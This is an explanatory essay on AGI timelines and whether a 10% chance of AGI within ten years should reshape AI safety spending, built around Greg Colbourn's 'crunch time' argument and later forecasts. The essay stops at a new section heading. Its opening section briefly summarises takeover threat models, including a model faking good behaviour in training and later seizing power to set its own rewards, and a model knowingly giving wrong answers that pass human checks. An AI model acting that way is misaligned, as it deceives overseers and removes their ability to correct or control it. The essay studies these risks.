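# Whether a 10% chance of AGI within ten years should change how the AI safety field spends its money and effort

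## AGI timelines and the resources of the AI safety field

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled humans. Nobody knows when it will arrive, and forecasts range from a few years to centuries. The date matters to the AI safety field, meaning the researchers, policy staff, organisations and funders working to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. A safety method that takes fifteen years to develop does little good if AGI arrives in five, and a method developed quickly for today's systems may be obsolete if AGI takes forty.

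Capabilities work makes AI systems more able, whatever their aims. Alignment research tries to make those systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Some writers also use "alignment" for a property of the system itself. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Misalignment is the opposite propensity. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, defines misalignment more narrowly, as cases where the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Its example is a model that confidently gives wrong answers that pass human checking, although the model has the information to tell that they are wrong. A hacker using a model to attack critical infrastructure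 is misuse, which calls for different defences.

Much of the field's concern is with AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several accounts of how this could happen. In one, a model fakes good behaviour during training, wins enough trust for its developers to deploy it, and later seizes power so that it can permanently set its own rewards. "Loss of control" is a broader term that also covers a passive route, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control.

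### Why the definition of AGI moves the forecast

Definitions of AGI differ in whom the machine must match, on which tasks and at what cost. Shah and colleagues set the bar at the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, lists a much lower bar from older surveys, which requires AI only to carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. A forecaster who expects steady progress will give a later date for the higher bar, so two forecasters can give different dates even if they agree about how fast AI is progressing.

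Two similar questions in a 2023 survey of AI researchers produced forecasts 69 years apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2024) reports a combined forecast of a 50% chance that, by 2047, unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the full automation of labour, which concerns occupations instead of tasks, the corresponding year was 2116, even though an occupation is only a bundle of tasks. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that respondents may have pictured people staying on in a few jobs that machines could do better, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought about the questions very carefully. Sarma and colleagues add that different framings of a single definition can move answers by ten to fifteen years.

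Public forecasting sites face a further difficulty because they need a test that someone can eventually mark as passed or failed. Metaculus, which pools the predictions of many forecasters, uses a four-part test for AGI that includes robotic manipulation. 80,000 Hours considers this test too strict, since robotics lags behind other abilities and a system could transform office work without it. The organisation also considers it too loose, since a system could pass and still be unable to complete a long project or produce a new scientific insight.

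Other forecasters predict a milestone short of AGI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They think it will probably come in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their forecast is about AI research, so it is for a different event than the survey's 2047 date.

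Transformative AI is a related term for AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of scientific progress. The term refers to effects, whereas most definitions of AGI refer to abilities. As with AGI, the threshold varies. Sarma and colleagues trace the idea to Holden Karnofsky, whose 2016 definition required a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often take this to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

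AI's effects can also lag behind its abilities. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capable system first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when businesses widely use it, and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. AI may spread much faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Even so, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

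For someone trying to prevent an AI takeover, the date when AGI first exists usually matters most, because a dangerous system can do harm before it goes on sale. But that date is an imperfect marker of danger, since a system might do most cognitive work well and have little capacity to pursue its own goals, while a system well short of AGI might still be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology.

### A timeline is a probability distribution

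In AI safety, a "timeline" is a probability distribution over the date at which AGI or transformative AI arrives. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2080. Her 10% date is 2030, and her median date, by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, is 2040. The remaining 10% covers all later dates and the possibility that AGI never arrives.

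A forecaster can give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and still expect it around 2040. If a newspaper reported these dates separately, they would look like rival predictions, though both describe the same view. The survey by Grace and colleagues has a similar gap, with a combined forecast that gives machines a 10% chance of outdoing humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

Even "around 2040" is more precise than her forecast. If we assume for simplicity that the probability is spread evenly between the dates she named, the decade from 2030 to 2040 has 40 percentage points, or four a year, and the next four decades have another 40, or one a year. The chance that AGI arrives between 2038 and 2042 is then 10% (8% before 2040 and 2% after), the same as the chance she gives to its arriving by 2030.

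Her dates will also move if 2030 comes without AGI, even if she has learned nothing else. She removes the 10 percentage points she had given to AGI by 2030 and rescales the remaining 90. Half of 90 is 45, and on the even spread she reaches that total in 2045, so her median is now five years later. Her 10% date moves only to 2032. Neither change means that her first forecast was wrong, since it gave a 90% chance to AGI arriving after 2030.

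Reporters sometimes misreport changes in timeline forecasts. The AI Futures Project, to which Lifland and Halstead belong, published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct what it called substantial errors about its views in news articles. The Guardian, for example, ran a headline about a leading expert delaying his timeline for humanity's possible destruction.

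### What the field can allocate, and who decides

Money is the easiest resource to save for later. A foundation that holds back a million dollars this year can invest it and spend the proceeds in 2035, but a researcher who spends 2027 on unrelated work can't add that year to a later project. Money saved until the last moment may not be enough to hire many researchers, because people need time to learn the subject and organisations need time to absorb them.

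AI labour is research and other work that AI systems do, and a funder buys it as computing time. It doesn't require years of schooling, and a dollar may buy better work next year than this year. Language models drafted most of the RAND study's text, for example, while the human team set the outlines, checked the claims and corrected the errors, which included citations of papers that did not exist. Sarma and colleagues say this let a small team work faster and cover more ground, though it still took sustained human effort. Companies are also using AI labour to build stronger AI. Lifland and colleagues cite an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI.

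Political attention is harder to plan for. A funder can pay for policy research and public campaigns but cannot guarantee that legislators will take an interest, or save that interest for later. Legislators may take an interest after an accident or a startling new model and then turn to other issues. Having a workable proposal ready when they do may take years of earlier work.

Several groups control these resources. Philanthropic funders such as Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, decide what to support and how much capital to hold back. AI companies divide their staff and computing power between capabilities and alignment, and spend far more on capabilities. They also hold information that outsiders lack. Sarma and colleagues judge that the leading companies are best placed to track how much AI is speeding up AI research, but note that each may be reluctant to share the figures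 while its rivals do not. Governments pass laws, fund science and run testing bodies such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. Individuals choose their own careers. A student, for example, may be choosing between a doctorate and a job that starts next month.

These people could accept the same timeline and still act differently. A government official is responsible for security in a way that a venture capitalist is not, and the head of an AI company can redirect staff faster than a research funder can build a new institute.

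### Direct work, capacity building and expected value

Direct work addresses the risk itself, for instance by training a model to be more honest, testing whether it can help make a weapon, or drafting a law. Capacity building increases the amount or quality of direct work that people can do later. It includes training researchers and founding an organisation or a new field of study.

Suppose a researcher gives half her time, from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, to training two students who will then be as productive as she is. The training costs two researcher-years of direct work. If AGI arrives just as the students finish, the field has lost those two years and gained nothing. If AGI arrives at the start of 2040, the students have worked nine years each, and the field has eighteen researcher-years in return for two. The break-even point is the start of 2032. (The sum assumes that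 the students would not have entered the field anyway, which is often the doubtful part.)

Timelines also affect the choice among kinds of direct work. Shah and colleagues observe that some safety approaches might offer strong theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time, while others are rougher but ready sooner. They find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, without claiming that this is likely, and therefore favour methods that engineers could quickly apply to current systems.

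The standard way to weigh such choices is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects. The quick project does 20 units of good if AGI arrives by 2030 and 1 unit if it arrives later. The slow project does 4 units of good if AGI arrives after 2030 and none if it arrives by then. A unit could be a tiny fixed reduction in the chance of AI takeover.

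With a 10% chance of AGI by 2030, the quick project has an expected value of 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 units. The slow project has an expected value of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so it is the better choice, even though the quick project would do five times as much good in its best case as the slow project would in its own. If the chance of early AGI rises to 20%, the quick project becomes the better choice, with an expected value of 4.8 against 3.2. The two projects break even at a chance of about 13%. Even at a 10% chance, the funder would have reason to switch to the quick project if it would do 30 units of good in the early case instead of 20, because its expected value would then be 3.9.

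The probability of early AGI is only one of the numbers a funder needs. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about forecasts in general, that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance. The funder also needs estimates of how much good a given effort would do if AGI came early or late, which are harder to find and disputed within the field. These estimates bear directly on the proposal that a 10% chance of AGI within ten years should count as crunch time, because they affect whether, and how much, the nearness of AGI should change what funders, companies, governments and individuals do.

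## The proposal that a 10% chance of AGI within ten years marks crunch time

On 1 March 2022 Greg Colbourn published a short post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. By his account, most people in the movement thought about AGI in terms of median dates, which they put between 2050 and 2060. Colbourn (2022), in *AGI x-risk timelines*, argued that they should plan around the 10% date instead. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.)

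### The argument

The post has only four paragraphs, and its argument has five steps:

1. AGI poses an existential risk to all known sentient life.
2. With so much at stake, the deadline for adequate preparation is the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, not the median date.
3. A chance of AGI of at least 10% within at most ten years counts as crunch time.
4. The chance is already that high.
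5. AGI risk is therefore an urgent, immediate priority.

Colbourn added the step about the deadline nine days after publication, when he noticed a gap in his reasoning. The original text went straight from the size of the stakes to the definition of crunch time.

The deadline in Colbourn's rule is the date by which a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving, and she could adopt it whether that date was 2030 or 2090. The ten-year limit adds that she is in crunch time if the date is within ten years. In 2022, a forecaster with a 10% date of 2030 and a median date of 2040 had eighteen years to prepare if she planned around her median. Under Colbourn's rule, she had eight and was already in crunch time.

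Colbourn does not derive the ten years from anything, such as an estimate of how long alignment research will take. If preparation takes twenty years, a 10% chance of AGI within fifteen years already leaves too little time, but if it takes three, a 10% chance within eight years leaves time to spare.

He also treats the 10% figure as approximate. When Stefan Schubert, a commenter, disputed that experts agreed on a figure that high, Colbourn replied that 6 or 7% within ten years would not change his actions much. Part of his aim was to get people to state their 10% dates prominently. A reader could do that without accepting that anything drastic follows from it.

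### The alien analogy

Colbourn supports the argument with an analogy adapted from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In Russell's version, aliens email humanity to say that they will arrive in fifty years. In Colbourn's, astronomers spot something that looks like a spacecraft heading roughly towards Earth, and there is a 10% chance that aliens will land in the next ten to fifteen years. He argues that humanity would do far more about this than it was doing about AGI. In a footnote, he wonders whether it would, since people might argue endlessly over whether the evidence justified the 10%, or flatly deny it.

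The analogy does show why a median can be a poor guide. The most likely outcome is that no aliens come, so a planner who considered only that outcome would do nothing, which seems reckless.

The alien analogy is less helpful for deciding what to do about the other 90%. If the object turns out to be a comet, the danger is over. In most AGI forecasts, much of the other 90% is AGI arriving later, so a field that spent everything on the early case would have nothing left for the later ones. People could also decide not to build AGI, but they could not stop the aliens from coming.

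### The chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives

Colbourn noted that the danger depends on both when AGI arrives and the probability of doom if it does. In his first version, he guessed that most people in alignment would put this probability above 50%, given the state of their research, and he invited correction. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who was later first author of Google DeepMind's paper on its safety approach, replied, "It's wrong." Colbourn replaced his guess the same day with 30%, the median answer in a survey of people working on AI risk.

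The lower figure surprised him, and he asked what would make AGI turn out safe. Perhaps people expected it to be aligned by default, or expected researchers to solve the problem in time. Shah answered in the comments on *AGI x-risk timelines* with a short reading list, including a newsletter issue on why AI risk might be solved without extra work by longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future).

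The survey's 44 respondents estimated the chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The 30% is therefore somewhat different from what Colbourn had guessed at, since it can include outcomes short of extinction. It also covers AGI arriving at any date, which allows for progress in alignment before then. Colbourn expected a higher figure for AGI within ten years. He proposed a new survey in which people would give their 10% date and then the chance of doom if AGI came in that year.

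elifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, put a similar question to forum users that September. His own estimate of the overall risk was about 50%. It was 60% if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2030 and 45% if it arrived after 2060, so an early date made catastrophe more likely in his view, but not by a great deal.

If we use the surveyed 30% anyway, a 10% chance of AGI by 2032 implies a 3% chance that AGI arrives by then and leads to existential catastrophe. With Colbourn's original guess, that chance would be at least 5%. Both figures are very high for an existential risk, so Shah's correction weakens the argument but doesn't refute it.

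The stakes are more contested outside the AI safety field. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which suggested that existential risk was not their main worry. The survey is weaker evidence against Colbourn than it may appear, because a researcher can worry more about disinformation, for example, and still think AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction.

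### From crunch time to a hundredfold increase

Three days after the post appeared, the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked what effective altruists should do differently if they took it seriously. He said they would have to accept that a 10% chance within ten years is crunch time, that the chance is in fact that high, and that crunch time means doing much more than they do now. Colbourn uses the alien analogy to suggest the need to do more but does not argue for it separately.

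Colbourn answered that the movement should allocate about 100 to 1,000 times more resources to the problem, though he acknowledged that this might be too much for effective altruism as it stood. He added that in an ideal world, alignment would get more resources than capabilities. He also endorsed most of the AI risk proposals suggested to the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that closed when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed later that year.

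None of the five steps yields these numbers. Someone could agree that AGI risk is an immediate priority and conclude that the field should double its spending, or spend the same amount on quicker projects. A hundredfold increase makes sense only if the field can turn the extra money into useful work, and if the last dollar added would still do more good there than elsewhere. For a field that spends $100 million a year, Colbourn's range would mean an annual budget of $10 billion to $100 billion.

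The comparison with capabilities spending needs its own argument, because none of the five steps involves that spending. AI companies set it largely for commercial reasons. An equal sum for alignment might be far more than researchers could use, or too little to make AGI safe.

The label can also affect individual careers. On a forum page titled *Is it crunch time yet?*, one safety researcher answered that it was not, and advised newcomers to follow a normal plan, such as getting into the best doctoral programme they could. The researcher would rather have well-trained colleagues in five or ten years than poorly trained ones immediately. This view is compatible with a 10% chance of AGI within ten years, because a student starting a five-year doctorate would still have a 90% chance of at least five years to use it before AGI arrived.

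### The 2026 update

In *AI Risk timelines*, Colbourn (2026) revised the argument on 5 January 2026 and moved his 10% date to that year. He took the date from a web page that combined forecasts from Metaculus and two prediction markets, Manifold and Kalshi, and showed roughly a 10% chance of AGI arriving before 2027. He accepted that other forecasts might put the 10% date in 2027, but thought having perhaps eighteen months left would still be a crisis.

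He also changed the goal for the deadline, which in 2022 was to solve alignment. By 2026 he assumed nobody would solve it within the year, and he called instead for a global treaty banning superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

Colbourn had therefore used much the same reasoning about stakes and deadlines to support first alignment research, which philanthropists can fund, and then a treaty, which only governments can sign. A treaty would raise alignment's share of resources by cutting capabilities work rather than by adding alignment researchers. The nearer deadline helps explain the switch. Colbourn kept the alien analogy, but it suits a treaty less well, because no agreement on Earth would turn a spacecraft around.

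A commenter called fergusq objected that the forecasts were about a different kind of AGI from the one in the warning. One Metaculus question, on "weak" AGI, asks when a single system will be able to do four things:

- pass a version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation
- resolve ambiguous pronouns as well as a human
- score well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam
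- learn and complete the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play

A system could do all of this, fergusq argued, and be no danger to anyone.

Colbourn agreed that he had left out a step, and he added to the post that AGI would automate AI research and rapidly improve itself until it became a lethal superintelligence. He also argued that a single system that could do such different tasks could do many others. fergusq replied that a developer could train one network on just those four tasks. Colbourn accepted this but noted that no one seemed to have done it.

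This objection is serious because the argument works only if "AGI" means the same thing in the forecast as in the warning. Colbourn thought the most relevant test would be whether a system could do AI research as well as the best staff at AI companies, and fergusq recommended forecasting that directly. But Colbourn thought it might be too late to stop a system by the time anyone could confirm that it had passed.

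Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, disputed both probabilities. He put the chance of AGI in 2026 at no more than 10%, and the chance of doom if it came at no more than 10%, for a combined risk of at most 1%. He still considered AI risk among the most important things to work on, but not an emergency. A harsher critic, commenting on *AI Risk timelines*, put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000 and found Colbourn's view no more credible than a 10% chance of hostile aliens arriving that year. The analogy takes the 10% as given, so it cannot persuade someone who thinks this.

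### Three meanings of "crunch time"

Colbourn proposes that crunch time begins when the forecast chance of AGI within ten years reaches 10%, even if AI systems are still weak and AGI is most likely decades away.

Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy in 2024 and now works at METR, uses "crunch time" to mean the period when AI is rapidly accelerating AI research. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025, she suggested that by default this period might last only about twelve months before AI became powerful enough to take over the world. She expects AI labour to be unusually valuable during that period, and has considered whether funders should prepare to buy a lot of it.

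The blog post *Slowing AI* uses "crunch time" for the period shortly before developers deploy "critical" models, roughly those that could cause a catastrophe. Alignment research may be far more productive then, because researchers will have stronger models to help them and a clearer idea of what the dangerous ones will look like. Companies can also apply safety measures to the critical model itself once it exists. The post cautions that the size of the advantage is unclear. Colbourn does not expect alignment research to become much more productive at that stage, so he has less reason to save effort for it.

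The year 2022 was crunch time in Colbourn's sense, for anyone who shared his forecast, but not in Cotra's. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) summarises METR's measurements, which found that GPT-3.5 could then do tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, far too little to take over AI research. By May 2026 the figure had risen to about 12 hours, and Clark judged that AI could automate a major component of AI research and speed up everyone working on it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) also describes AI as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies, but says that only some observers think full automation is near. 2026 is therefore much harder to classify than 2022 by Cotra's definition.

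Confusing these meanings can lead to bad decisions. Cotra recommends that during crunch time, in her sense, people focus on very short-term work and avoid projects with long lead times. A researcher who heard in 2022 that crunch time had begun, and followed that advice, might have dropped a four-year project that could be finished by now.

Cotra's crunch time might also come at a different time from the one in *Slowing AI*. She describes an unlucky case in which AI systems become brilliant at AI research but remain poor at everything else, including safety research. In that case, AI progress would be accelerating rapidly, but alignment research would be no more productive than before.

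It may also be hard to tell when crunch time has begun. In *What's going on with 'crunch time'?*, rosehadshar (2023) treats it as a concentrated period of important decisions, which might last a day or five years and might come at different times for people in government and in AI companies. She had seen no work on concrete signs that such a period was starting. Cotra acknowledges that if an AI system became superintelligent within days or weeks of crossing some threshold, people would probably not notice until it was too late. Colbourn's rule could still give a warning in that case because it requires only a forecast, but the warning would be only as reliable as the forecast.

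## Whether the chance of AGI within ten years is above 10%

Colbourn's fourth step is the factual claim that the chance of AGI within ten years had already reached 10%. He supported it with other people's forecasts, which have changed a great deal since March 2022. The claim was close to the truth then, though experts did not agree on it. As of December 2026, nearly every published forecast is above 10%.

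### The evidence in March 2022

Colbourn relied mainly on Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who had put the chance of transformative AI within fourteen years at more than 10%. Karnofsky's estimate drew on a series of long reports, reviewed by outside experts, that approached the question from different angles. Colbourn described an "increasingly broad consensus" behind 10% within ten years.

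Stefan Schubert objected that Karnofsky's estimate covered fourteen years, not ten, and that one person's conclusion does not show that the experts agree, however many of them that person had consulted. Colbourn himself converted Karnofsky's estimate to get his fallback figure of 6 or 7% within ten years. The arithmetic supports this figure if the chance is the same every year, since 10% over fourteen years then comes to about 7% over ten. For the ten-year chance to reach 10%, Karnofsky's "more than 10%" would have to be about 14%.

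Colbourn's other evidence was weaker. Most of the people he had spoken to on an introductory AGI safety course gave at least a 10% chance of AGI within ten years, but people who expect AGI soon are more likely to take such a course. He also mentioned Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had believed since 2009 that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

Schubert asked for survey data, and a commenter who was preparing the results of a 2019 survey supplied some. Respondents put the chance of AGI by 2032 at around 8%, so Schubert was right that experts had not converged on 10%. But few sensible plans would depend on the difference between 8% and 10%, and the respondents had answered three years earlier, before the release of GPT-3.

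### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, most recently in December 2024, and published the latest results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. The sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to, and the answers are now two years old.

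Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, is among the best-known forecasters who expect AGI soon. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues that the timing is much more uncertain. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% interval, the range between his 10% and 90% dates, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's runs from about three years from now to more than a hundred. The blogger Scott Alexander's forecast, in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, falls between theirs.

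For the forecasting platforms, the table uses the combined 10% date that Colbourn cited in January 2026. The median is from Metaculus alone. Within five years, the average Metaculus forecast for AGI went from about fifty years away to about five years away.

| Forecaster | Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2027 | 2030 |
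| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress | about 2029 | 2038 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2027 or earlier | 2034 |
| Forecasting platforms | Tests such as Metaculus's four-part one | 2026 | around 2030 |
| AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2027 (2023 survey) | 2042 (2024 survey) |
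| AI researchers | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2037 (2023 survey) | 2098 (2024 survey) |

Only the last row has a 10% date more than ten years away, and it is only slightly more. Researchers gave that date in 2023. Their median for the same question has since moved eighteen years earlier, so their 10% date may now be within ten years too.

If a forecaster thinks the chance of AGI is the same every year, her ten-year chance is below 10% only if her median is later than about 2092. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI and a prominent advocate of long timelines, has given 2045 as his median for the full automation of remote work, which implies about a 30% chance within ten years on the same assumption. The assumption doesn't suit a forecaster who thinks several breakthroughs must come first, because she will put less of her probability in the early years.

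These forecasts are not independent. Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, so his agreement with Kokotajlo adds little evidence. Ord keeps his distribution wide partly because other experts disagree.

### The evidence that moved the forecasts

METR tracks AI progress by estimating how long skilled people need for a large set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, whereas the best model in March 2025 managed about an hour on the older set. If time horizons kept growing at this rate, which is tenfold a year, they would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by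 November 2027.

That trend is hard to turn into a date for AGI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an AI system would need before a company could do without human programmers, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough. Measurements of the longest time horizons are also noisy. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she had called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), after METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, more than double the January record. But the 95% confidence interval for that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although METR had by then moved to harder tasks.

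Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitics, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI researchers underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. In the December 2024 survey, researchers expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

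Forecasters did much better on the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. His results are therefore a good reason to forecast earlier dates for AI abilities, but a weaker reason to expect early economic upheaval. They also don't show how much further AI has to go, since a forecaster can greatly underestimate how quickly AI will improve on a mathematics test and still be right that other abilities needed for AGI are decades away.

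The biggest recent change in forecasts followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. In August, Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November below 4%. Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues responded by extending several recent trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation. Most of these projections had an AI that could replace a company's human researchers arriving in 2027, and the latest date was mid-2028.

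The group now estimates a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's August update, Kokotajlo's earlier figure was 23%.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely heavily on about a year of data from one company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for how much faster Anthropic's benchmark scores are now rising. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the shift was in the right direction but worried that some people were overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below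 50%.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved later. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in November 2025. A median of 2035 still meant about a 50% chance of AGI within ten years, so his estimate stayed far above Colbourn's threshold.

### The case for later dates

Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, makes the best recent case against the shortest timelines. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that time horizons exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work, which is messier than a test with a checkable answer. He relies on internal data from OpenAI and Google. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents had a 46% success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, while METR's tests suggest a success rate of about 50% on 27-hour tasks. Naam also finds that the gap between AI's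 performance on real work and the forecasts is growing.

If we take three hours as typical of OpenAI's tasks, the gap is a factor of nine, or a little over three doublings. AI would close it in about a year at METR's pace, or about two years at half that pace. Naam's evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will replace human researchers in 2027, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AGI will arrive by 2036, unless progress in real work slows sharply.

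AI also does worse at tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Ord argued in July 2026 that coding may not be the bottleneck in AI research. Researchers also have to decide which experiments to run, spot the important conceptual problems and invent new architectures, and he thought current systems had not shown they could do these things. He allowed that AI may eventually do this creative work too.

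One likely cause of these weaknesses is how developers train AI models. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check millions of attempts and reward the good ones. But Ord argues that an AI learning to run a café this way might have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones before it learned to run a profitable one. If most valuable work is like running a café, progress in mathematics is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive.

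Growth in data and computing power may slow as well. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarises a report by an international panel of experts, which found that developers are running into limits on both. Ord adds that some of the recent growth came from companies diverting existing chips to AI, which they can do only once. For reasons like these, he thinks AGI could easily be more than a decade away, but he still gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by about 2029.

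A sceptic who puts the ten-year chance below 10% has to be confident that AI lacks something essential and that nobody will supply it by 2036. A commenter on Colbourn's 2026 post put the chance by the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000, arguing that the well-known forecasting models rest on their creators' guesses. Their reliance on guesses is a good reason to distrust a precise date, but it doesn't show that AGI is far away. The commenter also cited the views of most AI experts, but the surveyed researchers' answers imply a chance thousands of times higher on one definition and hundreds of times higher on the other.

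### What the forecasting questions test

fergusq, the commenter who objected that a system could pass Metaculus's "weak" AGI test and be harmless, made the same complaint about the site's harder question. That question involves a stricter Turing test, assembling a model car from instructions, programming challenges and multiple-choice questions. fergusq thought a company might train a system for exactly these tasks to win publicity.

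A Metaculus question about AI systems that design other AI systems has a similar problem. A system can apparently qualify by building software that transcribes speech, even though the topic sounds much closer to the danger Colbourn describes. fergusq pointed out that a coding model could do this with public data and a standard training script, without inventing anything. Some commenters on Metaculus were already arguing that AI had met the condition, while others seemed to have a more demanding test in mind, so a forecast that combines their answers is partly a forecast of how people will read the question.

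These objections seriously weaken the platforms' 10% date of 2026, but they don't apply to Ord's forecast, because he defines his event by the danger itself. His definition is harder to test, since people could argue for years over whether an AI system was capable of taking over the world. Ord accepts this drawback. The automation of 99% of remote jobs, for example, would be easier to judge, but a planner would still have to work out whether the danger came before or after it.

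### What the threshold can still decide

The ten-percent rule now gives the same result for very different forecasts. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 implied a 76% chance that AI would match top human experts by January 2037. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI by about the same date at a little under 50%. Both forecasts meet the rule's threshold for crunch time, and both would still meet it if their ten-year chances fell to 11%.

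Their forecasts have different consequences for a student about to start a five-year doctorate, although she would get the same answer by applying the rule to either one. Ord's figures imply about a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives before she finishes. The AI Futures Project's newer figures imply a 35 to 65% chance that AI can do all white-collar work before 2028, when she would have almost four years left.

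In 2022, some estimates of the chance of AGI within ten years were just below 10% and others were well above it. A 10% chance can still give a government reason to prepare if it has done nothing because it assumes AGI is a problem for later generations. But for a funder who already accepts that chance, the figure doesn't help her decide whether to double spending, save the money or switch to quicker projects. She needs to know how the probability is spread across the years before and after each project would produce results.

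## Whether an unlikely early date should set the deadline

People often plan for an unlikely early date. A traveller allows for heavy traffic even if the road will probably be clear, because missing a flight is worse for her than waiting an hour at the gate. How early she should leave depends on how much worse it is. A similar comparison shows when Colbourn is right to treat the 10% date as the deadline for AGI preparation, and when another date would be better.

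### When the 10% date is the best deadline

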